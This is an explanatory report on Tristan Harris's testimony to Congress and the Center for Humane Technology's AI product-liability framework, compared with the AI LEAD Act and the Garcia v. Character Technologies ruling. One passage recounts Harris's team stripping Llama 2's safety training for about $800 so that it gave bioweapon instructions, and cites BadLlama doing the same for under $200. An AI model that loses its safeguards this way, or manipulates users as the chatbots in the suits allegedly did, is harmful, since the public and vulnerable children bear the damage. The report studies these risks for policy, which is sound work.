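# Tristan Harris's policy proposals and congressional engagement on AI

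## Who is Tristan Harris, and what has he told members of Congress?

Tristan Harris is an American technology ethicist, a former Google designer and a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology (CHT), a US nonprofit that campaigns and writes policy proposals on the social effects of technology. He became known as a critic of social media, and many people first encountered him in the 2020 documentary *The Social Dilemma*. Since 2023 most of his public work has been about artificial intelligence, though his message has changed less than his subject. Harris tells lawmakers that companies competing under bad incentives will do predictable harm, whatever their employees intend, and that only outside pressure can change those incentives. CHT's policy staff write much of the detailed policy that follows from this view, so a CHT document is not always a statement by Harris.

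Harris begins the story of his career with the magic tricks he performed as a child, which he says taught him that a magician only has to know the audience's weaknesses, not be cleverer than the audience. At Stanford he studied in the Persuasive Technology Lab, which researched how software changes behaviour, and his project partner there was a future co-founder of Instagram. Google bought his company in 2011. In an interview with the podcaster Chris Williamson, which The Singju Post (2026) transcribed, Harris recalls sending 50 colleagues a slide presentation about how a few dozen designers in San Francisco were reshaping everyone else's mental environment. Hundreds of employees were soon reading it at once, and this led to his job as a design ethicist. He later founded CHT with Aza Raskin, whose father began Apple's Macintosh project. According to a Milken Institute speaker biography, Time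 magazine included Harris in its 2023 list of influential people in AI, and he appears in *The AI Doc*, a documentary that opened in March 2026.

### The argument about engagement, 2019 to 2021

On 25 June 2019, a subcommittee of the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing on persuasive technology. In his written testimony, *Optimizing for Engagement*, Harris (2019) set out the argument he would later apply to AI. It centers on engagement, the time and attention that users give a product, which companies measure and often design for. Advertising ties a platform's profit to engagement. Because people's attention is limited, platforms compete for it by appealing to cruder and cruder impulses, which Harris called a "race to the bottom of the brain stem".

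He said the race began with small design tricks, such as the "pull to refresh" gesture, which rewards the user at random as a slot machine does, and the endless feed, which removes natural stopping points. In his account, companies then added follower counts and likes, which made people seek attention from one another, and after that they competed on algorithms. Harris told the senators that recommendations drove 70% of YouTube's traffic, and that a system predicting what will keep a viewer watching does not favour a calm, accurate video over an alarming one. He argued that addiction, polarisation, false news and teenage depression were connected harms with one cause, the business model, and CHT called them collectively "human downgrading".

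Harris said he had tried to change Google from the inside and failed because the company lacked the right incentive. He concluded that only legislators, shareholders, advertisers and the press could supply one. He also asked Congress to apply fiduciary law to the platforms. Negligence law commonly imposes a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm to others. A fiduciary, such as a lawyer, also owes loyalty. Harris thought the stricter standard fitted because a platform has more information about its users' weak points than a therapist or priest does, and sells influence over those users to third parties.

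Harris's argument about incentives is stronger than the evidence of harm he presented with it. He told the committee, for instance, that severe depressive symptoms among teenage girls rose 170% between 2010 and 2017 after almost two decades of decline. The timing suggests a link, but it doesn't show that social media caused the rise, let alone that any particular design feature did. A senator could doubt that figure and still accept that companies paid by the minute of attention will try to capture more minutes.

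Harris returned to Congress on 8 January 2020 for a hearing of the House Subcommittee on Consumer Protection and Commerce, "Americans at Risk: Manipulation and Deception in the Digital Age", The Sociable reported. There he shifted his focus from attention to infrastructure. Harris (2020) argued in *Unregulated Tech Mediation → Inevitable Online Deception → Societal Harm* that platforms had taken over functions that a whole society depends on, including news, elections and much of childhood, without the duties that usually come with running them. He compared the platforms to nuclear power, noting that nobody tells people who live near a reactor to buy their own radiation detectors.

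He also wrote that platforms, as owners of infrastructure, should carry more responsibility than car manufacturers, because a buyer can choose a safer car but a person cannot opt out of a network that everybody else uses. Product liability law makes car makers pay for the harm their defective products cause, so in 2020 Harris was asking for something beyond product liability. CHT made product liability the foundation of its 2024 liability framework for AI.

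The 2020 statement ended with six policy directions, much more specific than anything he had offered the Senate:

- a "digital update" for existing regulators in place of a new agency, so that the Securities and Exchange Commission would police fake clicks and fake accounts, and health agencies would make companies report each quarter how many users are addicted or depressed
- broadcasting rules for platforms with a broadcaster's reach
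- fiduciary duties towards users
- a separation of profit from attention
- limits on tools for manipulation, deepfakes included
- real penalties, such as temporary bans from a platform

Harris admitted that no regulation is perfect and that his would sacrifice some lesser benefits. He did not say how an agency would count addicted users or how a legislature would separate profit from attention.

His third appearance was on 27 April 2021, before the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. This time he testified alongside companies he was criticising. The hearing's official page, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Algorithms and Amplification* (2021), lists him with policy executives from Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. According to the committee's press release *Durbin*, Senator Dick Durbin, who then chaired the full committee, asked him why the United States had been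 so slow to respond to algorithms that hold users' attention and persuade them. Durbin sponsored a bill on liability for AI products four years later.

### The turn to AI

Harris dates his move into AI to January 2023. He told Williamson that people inside the major AI laboratories called him that month to say the arms race between their companies was out of control. He said they were referring to GPT-4, which OpenAI released two months later, and asked him to use his connections in Washington to warn the government. His years of testimony on social media had given him some access there. Harris names none of the callers, so his account is the only source for the story.

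In a June 2023 interview after President Biden's roundtable on AI, Harris urged National Public Radio listeners to call their members of Congress and ask for guardrails and international regulation (Kelly and Ermyas, 2023). He said he knew many people at AI companies who did not know how to safely manage even the systems that already existed.

Harris made much the same argument about AI that he had made about social media. Social media companies had raced for attention, and now AI companies were racing to release new capabilities. He thought that in both cases, a company that held back on its own would lose its place to one that did not.

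### The AI Insight Forum

Three months later he made that argument to most of the Senate. On 13 September 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, held the first of nine closed-door AI Insight Forums with the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young and the Democrat Martin Heinrich. Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*, counted 22 guests and more than 65 senators. The guests included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Bill Gates, the union leaders Liz Shuler and Randi Weingarten, the civil rights advocate Maya Wiley, and Deborah Raji, who studies bias in AI systems. Around 60% of the guests were well-known figures from technology companies. CHT had two places, for Harris and Raskin.

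The meeting ran for six hours in the Kennedy Caucus Room. Schumer questioned the guests for three hours in the morning, and Rounds took over after a break. Other senators could listen to the morning session but not ask questions. Fortune (2023) reported that Schumer departed from ordinary hearings because, he said, Congress needed to hear from experts in a highly technical field. He compared the process to the one behind the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American semiconductor manufacturing.

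Schumer asked the guests whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI, and all of them raised a hand. In *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*, the transcript of his remarks to reporters outside, he called this a message that Congress had to try to act. The answer committed the guests to little, because a chief executive who wants federal research money and light voluntary standards can say yes to that question, and so can a campaigner who wants a legal ban on releasing certain models. Miller's tracker records no new voluntary commitments from the companies and a clear disagreement over method. Some guests favoured a new AI agency, while others were content to rely on existing bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Fortune observed that the executives' recommendations largely matched their companies' interests.

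Harris, however, called the show of hands unprecedented and important in an interview on the sidelines, published as Fox Business' *Tech ethics expert warns AI race will 'end in tragedy'*. He said that the competition between AI companies would end in tragedy unless something slowed it. Asked whether AI threatened humanity, he said yes. He rejected the common objection that nobody can regulate a technology whose future is unknown, arguing that the direction of the race was visible because each company's release forces the others to release more. As an example, he said that anyone could now use voice cloning to imitate a person to their bank from three seconds of recorded speech, which no one could do a year earlier.

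He was vaguer about remedies than he had been in 2020. He told Fox that the response would not be "as simple as passing a law", and he acknowledged that the guests had not discussed in detail how to regulate. But he said he was hopeful, and he praised the senators for being willing to abandon their usual approach.

### The dispute over Llama 2

The sharpest exchange of the day concerned Llama 2, a language model Meta had made free to the public in July. The model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters, run it and modify it. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and cut off a customer, but it cannot take back weights it has published.

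Harris told the room that his team had spent $800 and a few hours removing Meta's safety controls from Llama 2, and that the altered model then answered requests with instructions for making a biological weapon. Zuckerberg retorted that anyone can find that information on the internet. This account comes from two unnamed people familiar with the meeting, cited in a Washington Post story that the Press Herald reprinted. In a statement afterwards, Harris said that Meta had "unilaterally decided for the whole world what was 'safe.'" The notes to the Center for Humane Technology's podcast episode *Inside the First AI Insight Forum in Washington* (2023) confirm that he and Raskin criticised Meta's model in front of Zuckerberg, so only the details of the confrontation depend on the unnamed sources.

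Politico published a less flattering account in March 2024. According to Benzinga's *Zuckerberg's Takedown Of Meta AI Bioweapon Access Claims*, Zuckerberg found the same information with a simple Google search and the room burst out laughing. An anonymous official said Harris's demonstration "wasn't the slam dunk Harris thought it would be". Benzinga's article is weak evidence of what Politico wrote, because it is second-hand and carries a notice that software produced part of the text.

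In both accounts, Harris warned about biological weapons and Zuckerberg answered by pointing to the internet. They differ on whether Zuckerberg only said the information was available or showed it, and on how the audience reacted. The Post's reporters, writing within a day or so, described a generally cordial atmosphere and mentioned no laughter. Politico's source was recalling the scene six months later, after open-weight models had become the subject of a lobbying battle in Washington, and an official who had taken a side might remember it in a way that favored that side. The same caution applies to the Post's two sources. Without a public transcript, nobody outside the room can determine which account is right.

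Harris and Zuckerberg were not quite disputing the same claim, so the laughter matters less than it seems to. Harris was demonstrating whether an outsider could remove the safeguards from a published model, while Zuckerberg was responding about whether people could get anything from the model without its safeguards that they couldn't find through a web search.

Harris was right that safety training can be removed. Neither account has Zuckerberg denying it, and a few weeks later Gade, Lermen and colleagues reported in *BadLlama* (2023) that they had undone the safety training of one version of Llama 2 for less than $200 while keeping its general abilities. The defence Meta brought to the meeting does not really answer his concern. In *Mark Zuckerberg’s Remarks at AI Forum*, Zuckerberg (2023) listed careful selection of training data, adversarial testing, safety training and extra filters from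 cloud providers, which would protect the systems "most people will actually use". The worry is people who want dangerous answers, and they can download the model and avoid the filters altogether.

Zuckerberg had the stronger case on whether Llama 2 added anything to a search engine, or at least Harris had not shown that it did. Alarming instructions are not necessarily correct, and neither account mentions a specialist who checked them or a comparison with what a novice could find alone. The research group Active Site later made that comparison in a randomised trial, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of biology tasks, some with AI models and the internet and others with the internet alone. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group finished the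 core sequence, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though not by enough to rule out chance.

That result favours Zuckerberg's reply for 2023, since the models in the trial were far stronger than Llama 2. It does not hold for long as a general defence of open release, because the trial tested the models of mid-2025 and models have improved a great deal since. Zuckerberg himself said Meta would reconsider its approach if systems came close to superintelligence. Harris worried that by then the company would have published many models that it could not recall. Altman took a position between the two, telling reporters that some open models were fine, that some future ones might not be, and that developers would have to evaluate them as they went.

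### The closed format, and what came after

Because the forum was closed, only fragments of this important exchange are public, and the format drew immediate criticism. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who attended, called closed sessions for technology giants a "terrible precedent" for writing laws and complained that Massachusetts voters had not sent her to Washington to sit without asking questions. Some journalists described the event as scripted political theatre. Others objected to the guest list, which in early reports included no women, civil rights leaders or AI researchers. Julia Stoyanovich, a New York University computer scientist who attended a later forum, regretted that the most visible of the nine forums was also unbalanced. Raji said she had spent her time in the room steering the discussion away from systems that might work too well and back to systems that already fail the people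 missing from their data.

The organisers held the meeting in private because they wanted candour and less of the grandstanding that cameras encourage. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican who had expected the meeting to amount to nothing, said she had learned a lot. But a public hearing would have left a transcript of Harris's claim, and any senator could have asked him what his team had tested.

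Harris attended only the first forum. He was not at the eighth, in December 2023, which covered catastrophic risks. Schumer asked each speaker there to estimate the probability of doom.

The four hosts published their conclusions in May 2024 as *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, usually known as the Senate AI roadmap. It drew on all nine forums and contained no bill. Its firmest recommendation was to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI research outside defence, a figure Schumer had already mentioned to reporters on the day of the first forum. The hosts left regulation to the Senate's committees. They encouraged the committees to study both of Harris's themes by considering whether the law needed clearer standards for holding AI developers and deployers accountable when their products harm consumers, and by looking into the policy implications of open and closed releases.

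There appears to be no public record of Harris testifying on AI at a formal congressional hearing since 2023, or of his briefing lawmakers in 2025 or 2026. He may still have met them privately, since such meetings often leave no public record. Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a private bipartisan briefing on the dangers of AI for 16 September 2026, but Harris was not among the speakers named in coverage of it. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, named the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and the researcher Ajeya Cotra.

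## How would the Center for Humane Technology's liability framework work?

*A Framework for Incentivizing Responsible Artificial Intelligence Development and Use* (2024), by CHT's policy staff, outlines a federal law that would apply to AI roughly the liability that car manufacturers already face. This is less than Harris had wanted for platforms in 2020. Developers of the riskiest AI systems would pay for harm that a reasonable design change or a better warning would have prevented. Those who tested their systems and published the results would get some protection in court.

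CHT wanted legislation because product liability applies to products, and in 2024 it was unclear whether courts would treat an AI system as a product or a service. The framework would classify AI systems as products by statute and treat their developers as manufacturers. In May 2025, a federal judge did not accept Character.AI's argument that its chatbot was a service outside product liability law, as Stanger and Schneier (2026) recount in *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not*. But one trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts, so a statute would still add certainty.

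### Scope

CHT calls the systems it wants to cover "inherently dangerous AI". A system can qualify because of its capabilities or its use. The capability criterion includes "dual-use foundation models", a term from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The order applied the term to general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that are good at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, or that someone could easily modify to be good at them. Models with safeguards still met the definition, so a company could not have avoided it by citing safety training of the kind Harris's team removed from Llama 2.

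The other route covers systems of any size that people use, or could foreseeably use, for certain purposes:

- decisions that significantly affect a person's access to the criminal justice system, housing, employment, credit, education, health care or insurance
- sorting groups of people by sensitive characteristics such as race or religion
- directly managing or operating critical infrastructure
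- vehicles, medical devices and the safety systems of other products
- influencing elections or voters
- collecting biometric data without consent (here only actual use counts)

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Congress could still copy the definition into a statute, but it would adopt a size threshold from 2023 that no current order supports. The safety test results that developers must publish under the framework were also to follow guidance described in the order.

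The omission of companion chatbots is more serious. The framework would probably cover a companion that runs on one of the largest models because of that model's capability, but it could miss one built on a smaller model. This is a strange gap for an organisation known for criticising products designed for engagement. By 2025 CHT was citing these products in its statement *New AI LEAD Act Sets Out to Hold Companies Liable*, on a Senate liability bill, which referred to testimony from parents whose children had died after chatbots manipulated them. Legislators could close the gap by adding companion chatbots to the list, and the legal theory already exists. In *A Liability Framework for AI Companions*, Gordon-Tapiero argues that a companion designed to maximise engagement and encourage dependence could count as defectively designed.

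Responsibility then depends on whether a party is a developer or a deployer. A developer designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies the system, and a deployer uses or operates it. A hospital that buys a system to sort patients by urgency is a deployer, but it takes on a developer's responsibilities if it materially changes the model. CHT places most of the liability on developers, reasoning that they can prevent harm at the lowest cost to society. They understand the systems best and have more bargaining power than their customers.

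The framework exempts small businesses, as the federal Small Business Administration defines them for each industry, when they deploy AI systems but not when they develop them. A small clinic that buys the triage system would be exempt, while a startup of the same size that builds one by modifying an open-weight model would face the full liability of a manufacturer.

### When a developer would have to pay

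An injured person would have to prove by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that the product was unreasonably unsafe and that this caused the harm. CHT allows only two grounds, unsafe design and inadequate warnings.

A design is unreasonably unsafe if, at the time of release, the likelihood and seriousness of the harm outweighed the burden of a safer design plus the usefulness that the safer design would have sacrificed. CHT gives the test in words, but it amounts to an inequality:

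likelihood × seriousness > burden of the safer design + usefulness lost

The wording is almost identical to that of the test the Washington State Legislature introduced in its 1981 product liability reforms. CHT mainly changed "manufacture" to "release" and dropped an explicit requirement that the alternative be practical and feasible, which it lists as evidence instead. It also left out the ordinary consumer's expectations, which the reforms had reduced from the main question to one factor among several, as a Washington court explained in *Falk v. Keene Corp*. Under CHT's test, a patient who reasonably expected a medical system to recognise a heart attack would still have to show that a better design was worth its cost.

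In an invented example, a medical triage system handles 1,000,000 consultations a year and causes 10 serious harms, each costing $2 million. The chance of serious harm is one in 100,000 per consultation, and the total harm is $20 million a year. A redesign would prevent 60% of that harm, or $12 million a year. If the redesign costs $5 million a year and reduces the system's usefulness by $3 million, the sacrifice is $8 million and the developer should have made the change. If the lost usefulness is $9 million, perhaps because a more cautious system sends many healthy people to hospital, the sacrifice is $14 million and the developer can keep the original design.

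The second result depends on comparing the sacrifice with the harm that the redesign prevents. A $14 million sacrifice would look worthwhile compared with all $20 million of harm, even though it would prevent only $12 million of it. CHT describes an alternative that would have prevented the harms in question, but does not spell out how to treat one that prevents only some of them. Congress would need to specify that. The claimant also has to connect the defect to their own injury, which could be difficult when the redesign would have spared six patients out of ten and nobody can tell which six.

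Real cases would rarely have such precise numbers. CHT suggests several kinds of evidence, including the precautions common in similar systems, the comparative costs of the two designs and any new harms the alternative would have caused. This evidence would help a court assess a triage system, but it would help much less with a model that might assist in a biological attack, because nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely that is. Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, observes in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that there are hardly any quantitative models of catastrophic AI risk. Such risks are the main reason for covering dual-use foundation models, so the design test is hardest to apply where the potential harm is greatest.

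The test for warnings is similar. A developer is liable if its instructions were inadequate given how likely and serious the harm was, and if it could and should have given better ones. Courts would consider whether testing could have revealed the danger before release, how much the likely user already knew, and whether the explanation was easy to understand. If the triage developer had tested its system only on adults and not told hospitals, an infant's parents might have a strong claim even if no better design existed, since a warning costs very little.

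The developer's duties continue after release. Once a reasonably prudent developer should have learned of a new danger, it has to act in good time. It can satisfy this duty by making reasonable efforts to issue updates or recalls, tell deployers how to avoid the harm and explain the risk to users. The duty is harder to apply to open-weight models, because their publisher cannot recall them. If "reasonable efforts" are enough, the publisher could meet its duty by releasing a corrected version and a warning, even if the dangerous version stayed in circulation.

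That makes the original decision to publish more important. CHT's duty of care extends to foreseeable misuse, and after Harris's demonstration a company would struggle to call the removal of safeguards unforeseeable. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, notes that courts have sometimes treated malicious hijacking as foreseeable, but that a developer has a stronger argument against liability when a third party has retrained the model and it behaves very differently.

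### Testing, disclosure and the presumption

The rest of the framework is meant to prevent harm before anyone sues. Developers would have to document testing at least as strict as the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidelines from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They would also have to reduce the risks they found as far as possible, consider alternatives and tell deployers about remaining vulnerabilities.

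Each developer would publish an AI Data Sheet, which CHT modelled on the safety sheets that accompany hazardous chemicals in American workplaces. It would describe the system's intended uses, the sources and volume of its training data, the foreseeable risks and what the developer did about them, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. The sheet would form part of the system's terms and conditions, so that users could rely on it when deciding whether the system suited their purpose. Developers of dual-use foundation models would also register their sheets with the Department of Commerce.

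The requirement to be "at least as strict as" NIST's guidelines is less exact than it sounds. Choi points out that the guidelines leave the choice of metrics and thresholds to "human judgment", and that NIST acknowledges a lack of consensus on how to measure AI risks reliably. Two developers could follow the guidelines, test very different things and both claim to comply. Without a more specific standard, courts would have to decide case by case what counts as compliance, which is the uncertainty CHT wants to remove.

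Developers and deployers that comply would receive a rebuttable presumption that they acted reasonably and met their duty of care. The plaintiff would have to prove otherwise. But a plaintiff suing a developer already has to prove that the product was unreasonably unsafe, so in theory the presumption adds very little.

The presumption could add more in practice. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*, Ball writes that American judges and juries routinely find safety problems in products that expert regulators had considered safe. With a presumption, a jury would have to start from the developer's compliance, and a judge might dismiss a weak case before trial. The presumption's value depends on how much evidence a plaintiff needs to overcome it, and CHT does not specify this. It would give developers a modest advantage if ordinary evidence were enough, but if Congress required something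 like clear and convincing evidence, it would be a serious obstacle for injured people, who usually know far less than the developer about how the product was tested.

The presumption also doesn't match the design test, because it concerns how a company behaved, while the test compares the product with a safer alternative. A developer might follow every NIST guideline and still release the triage system without the $8 million redesign. In that case, the Data Sheet could help the plaintiff by showing that the developer knew about the danger and chose not to fix it.

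The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, proposed the opposite presumption. Its *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (2024) recommended that courts presume negligence when a fairly advanced general-purpose system causes harm, and leave the developer to prove that it took reasonable care. The institute argued that the developer knows its own testing best. This would relieve plaintiffs of the difficulty of proving negligence, while CHT's version gives companies a reason to do the testing.

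Under CHT's framework, any person or company could sue a developer for damages or an injunction. Only the Attorney General could sue deployers for violations. The Attorney General could also sue developers, and could seek civil penalties. The Department of Commerce could ask a federal court to make developers or deployers meet the testing and disclosure requirements. A patient injured because a hospital carelessly used an AI system that was not defective would therefore have no claim against the hospital under the framework, and would have to rely on existing law such as medical malpractice.

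### Negligence or strict liability

Under negligence, a company pays for harm only if it was careless, while under strict liability it pays however careful it was. Choi prefers negligence for AI because it directs a court's attention to the people who design, test and maintain a system. He worries that product liability, by focusing on the product, lets engineers distance themselves from what they have made. Catherine Sharkey disagreed in a Lawfare essay the same month, arguing that developers' practices are often opaque and that courts do better to look for defects in the product itself.

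The two positions differ less than they seem to. Ball explains that in 1998 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law guide judges, adopted a test for design defects that compares risk with usefulness and resembles negligence. Choi agrees that ideas of reasonableness now govern most of product liability. CHT's test also weighs much the same factors as an ordinary negligence case. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* lists the negligence factors as foreseeable risk, the gravity of the harm and the burden of safeguards.

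CHT's test still differs from Washington's statute on foreseeability. According to LexPlug's summary of *Ayers v. Johnson & Johnson Baby Products Co*, the court read the statute as a "negligence-like" form of strict liability, in which the likelihood of harm means its probability, whether or not the manufacturer could have foreseen it. CHT's test uses nearly the same words, but the surrounding text refers to reasonable care and foreseeable use. A judge could therefore rule either way on a danger that no developer knew about at release, and AI systems often behave in ways their developers did not expect. CHT concedes in an endnote that foreseeability may be hard to prove for such systems, and suggests that a federal agency define it.

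For the most advanced systems, the Future of Life Institute proposed holding developers liable even if they had taken reasonable care. This strict liability would apply to developing models above a threshold such as 10^25 operations of training computation, by analogy with abnormally dangerous activities like running a nuclear plant. The institute argued that no amount of care can remove risks that developers cannot anticipate. It also wanted injured people to be able to recover their full damages from any company in the supply chain, with the companies dividing the cost among themselves.

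In the triage example, strict liability would lead to the same safety decisions as CHT's test. A developer that had to pay for every injury would spend $8 million to avoid $12 million in claims, but would not spend $14 million (assuming that lost usefulness reduces its revenue). But when it kept the original design, it would owe the injured patients $20 million, whereas under CHT's test it would owe them nothing for the design. So the choice between the two rules mainly determines who pays for harm that is too expensive to prevent. Strict liability also spares the court from working out whether a better design existed, which helps when only the developer has the data.

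Choi says that advantage exists only if developers know how to prevent a harm at a reasonable cost. Otherwise, strict liability produces no useful information and works only as a penalty. He accepts that people who think AI is not ready for public release should prefer strict liability for that reason. Ball doubts that liability of any kind does much about catastrophes, since managers tend to ignore such extreme costs. He thinks collective insurance, like the federally supported scheme for nuclear power, may eventually be a better way to handle catastrophes. His objection to liability applies to CHT's framework as much as to strict liability, and the required testing is the only part of the framework that really addresses it.

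The Future of Life Institute has since moved closer to CHT's approach. Its model bill for the states, *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), would treat the most powerful models as products under each state's existing liability law. Unlike CHT's framework, the bill would expressly void contracts that shift a developer's liability to the businesses that use its model.

### Objections to developer liability

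CHT's critics in technology policy disagree with its choice of defendant. Before CHT published its framework, Castro (2023) argued in *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum on “Privacy and Liability”* that liability should fall on the operators of AI systems. Daniel Castro directs the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, and Harris had attended an earlier forum in the same series. Castro reasoned that one language model may power both a customer service chatbot and a medical application, and that its developer cannot foresee the risks of each.

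CHT's framework works well when a triage system overlooks the same symptom in every hospital, because the developer can correct the error once for all of them. But if a single hospital uses the system on patients it was never meant for, the hospital is better placed than the developer to prevent the harm. In that case the framework relies on the developer's warnings and the Attorney General, who cannot pursue every careless hospital, so Castro's point has some force.

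Castro also warned that innovation would suffer if AI services faced liability that nearly identical services without AI did not. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes* similarly argues that a job candidate rejected because of race suffers the same harm whether a biased manager or a poor algorithm made the decision. Special rules for AI in such "high-risk" decisions could discourage employers from using systems that discriminate less than people do. CHT's design test partly addresses this concern, because courts must consider how much usefulness a safer design would sacrifice. The testing and disclosure requirements do not, because a tool without AI, such as an employer's spreadsheet, would not need a Data Sheet.

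CHT replies in *Policy in Action* that caution and innovation do not have to conflict. Companies would reduce risks in exchange for some protection from liability, and customers would adopt AI more readily if they could trust it. That is plausible, but CHT does not estimate what compliance would cost. Its claim that consumers harmed by AI currently have "no meaningful legal recourse" goes too far. Ball, who is wary of liability, thinks existing tort law probably applies to AI. Mackenzie Arnold of the Legal Priorities Project took a more measured view at the same forum as Castro. Arnold's *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023) predicts that existing law will work well in some respects, but warns that AI could also result in victims going uncompensated and the wrong people being penalised.

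In October 2025 CHT published an essay called *AI Product Liability: The Light-Touch Law with Heavyweight Impact*. Its newsletter *OpenAI’s plans for “erotica” proves why trust isn’t enough* introduced the idea as the principle that had made cars, food and medicine safer. "Light-touch" is a fair description of liability alone, because it requires no licence or new agency. It fits the 2024 framework less well, which adds mandatory testing, public disclosure, federal registration for the most capable models and civil penalties. Makers of cars, food and medicine answer to federal safety regulators as well as to the courts, so their record does not show how much liability would achieve alone.

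## Have Congress, the states and the courts made AI developers liable?

As of December 2026, Congress has not passed a law that makes AI developers liable for the harm their systems cause. The main attempt is the AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill that treats AI systems as products, which is the central idea of CHT's framework, but differs from the framework in most details. Families and state officials have sued under existing laws, and a federal judge has let product liability claims over a chatbot go ahead.

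### The AI LEAD Act

Senator Durbin, who had questioned Harris in 2021, previewed the bill on 16 September 2025 at a Judiciary subcommittee hearing on chatbots. Three parents testified (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*). Two of them, Megan Garcia and Matthew Raine, had lost teenage sons and were suing the companies involved. Durbin, a former trial lawyer, said the quickest solution was to give victims "a day in court". He and the subcommittee's Republican chair, Josh Hawley, introduced the bill on 29 September.

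The bill covers AI systems in general, while CHT wanted to cover only "inherently dangerous" ones. According to AI Standard of Care's *AI Product Liability*, the bill's definition includes any software that uses algorithmic methods and can make or assist predictions, recommendations or decisions. It therefore covers companion chatbots built on smaller models, which CHT's proposal left out. It might also cover ordinary software, such as a bank's old credit-scoring program.

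Under the text of the bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2937* (2025), an injured person could win a case against a developer by proving that any of these caused the harm:

- the developer did not take reasonable care in designing the system
- the developer did not take reasonable care in giving instructions or warnings
- the system did not live up to an express warranty, meaning a specific promise about it
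- the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when people used or misused it in a foreseeable way

The last two grounds, broken warranties and strict liability, are not in CHT's framework.

How much strict liability would add in practice is unclear. To prove careless design, a claimant would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. The bill does not clearly apply this requirement to the strict liability claim or explain what makes a system defective under that claim. The triage developer that declined a redesign because it would sacrifice $14 million to prevent $12 million of harm would probably defeat a careless design claim. Its injured patients could still bring the strict liability claim, and a judge would have to decide whether they too needed to show a better design. If they did, strict liability would add little; otherwise, the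 bill would go well beyond CHT's framework.

John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, objects to strict liability for AI because he thinks it could discourage systems that do far more good than harm. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) quotes him accusing strict liability's supporters of "epistemological arrogance" about what courts can know. His worry would apply to the triage system because the patients it saved would never appear in court.

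Another clause would let a court infer a defect from the circumstances, without proof of a specific fault, if the incident was of a kind that defects ordinarily cause and did not result solely from other causes. Plaintiffs would then not have to explain what happened inside the model, which even its developer often cannot do.

The bill and CHT's framework compare as follows:

| | CHT's framework | AI LEAD Act |
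|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | "Inherently dangerous" AI | AI systems in general |
| Grounds against developers | Unsafe design, inadequate warnings | Careless design, inadequate warnings, broken warranty, strict liability |
| Who may sue developers | Any person or company, the Attorney General | Individuals, classes, state attorneys general, the U.S. Attorney General |
| Who may sue deployers | The Attorney General | The same people who may sue developers, on narrow grounds |
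| Effect of meeting safety rules | Rebuttable presumption of reasonable care | Evidence that a court may consider |
| Testing and public disclosure | Mandatory | None required |
| Small businesses | Exempt as deployers | No exemption |
| Contracts that limit liability | No express ban | Unenforceable |

The bill therefore includes the liability half of CHT's proposal but not the half meant to prevent harm before anyone sues. It also omits CHT's reward for good behaviour. If a developer breaks a safety regulation, its product is defective with respect to the risk that regulation addresses, but a developer that follows every regulation can still lose a lawsuit.

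Although more people could sue deployers, the bill makes a deployer liable mainly for substantially modifying a system or intentionally misusing it. Like CHT's framework, it leaves careless use to existing law.

The ban on liability waivers addresses a complaint from the hearing. The third parent, who testified as Jane Doe, said Character.AI had forced her family into private arbitration under terms that her son supposedly accepted at 15 and that capped the company's liability at $100.

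The bill would also cover harm that happened before it became law, if the suit was filed afterwards. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg warns in *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* that this could be unfair to companies and raise constitutional problems. Developers cannot redesign what they have already released, so retroactive liability compensates people without making those releases safer.

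The bill appears to have stalled. BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service, lists five sponsors and no action since the Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced. It will lapse unless Congress passes it by early January 2027, when the current Congress ends. Durbin, who did not run for re-election, leaves the Senate at the same time.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

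Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself in February 2024, aged 14, after months of intimate conversations with Character.AI chatbots that imitated characters from *Game of Thrones*. That October she sued the company, its two founders and Google. Her claims included strict product liability and negligence, on the grounds that the app's design was dangerous for children and that nobody had warned parents.

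On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on the defendants' motions to dismiss in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the order decided only whether Garcia would have a case if she could prove them. Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* explains that she treated the app as a product only for claims that arose from defects in the app, not from the ideas or expressions in it. A missing age check would count as such a defect.

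The defendants also argued that the First Amendment barred the whole suit, because a chatbot's output is speech that its users have a right to receive. Conway agreed that the company could invoke its users' rights, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. In her view, the defendants had compared the chatbot to video games and social media without explaining how they were similar.

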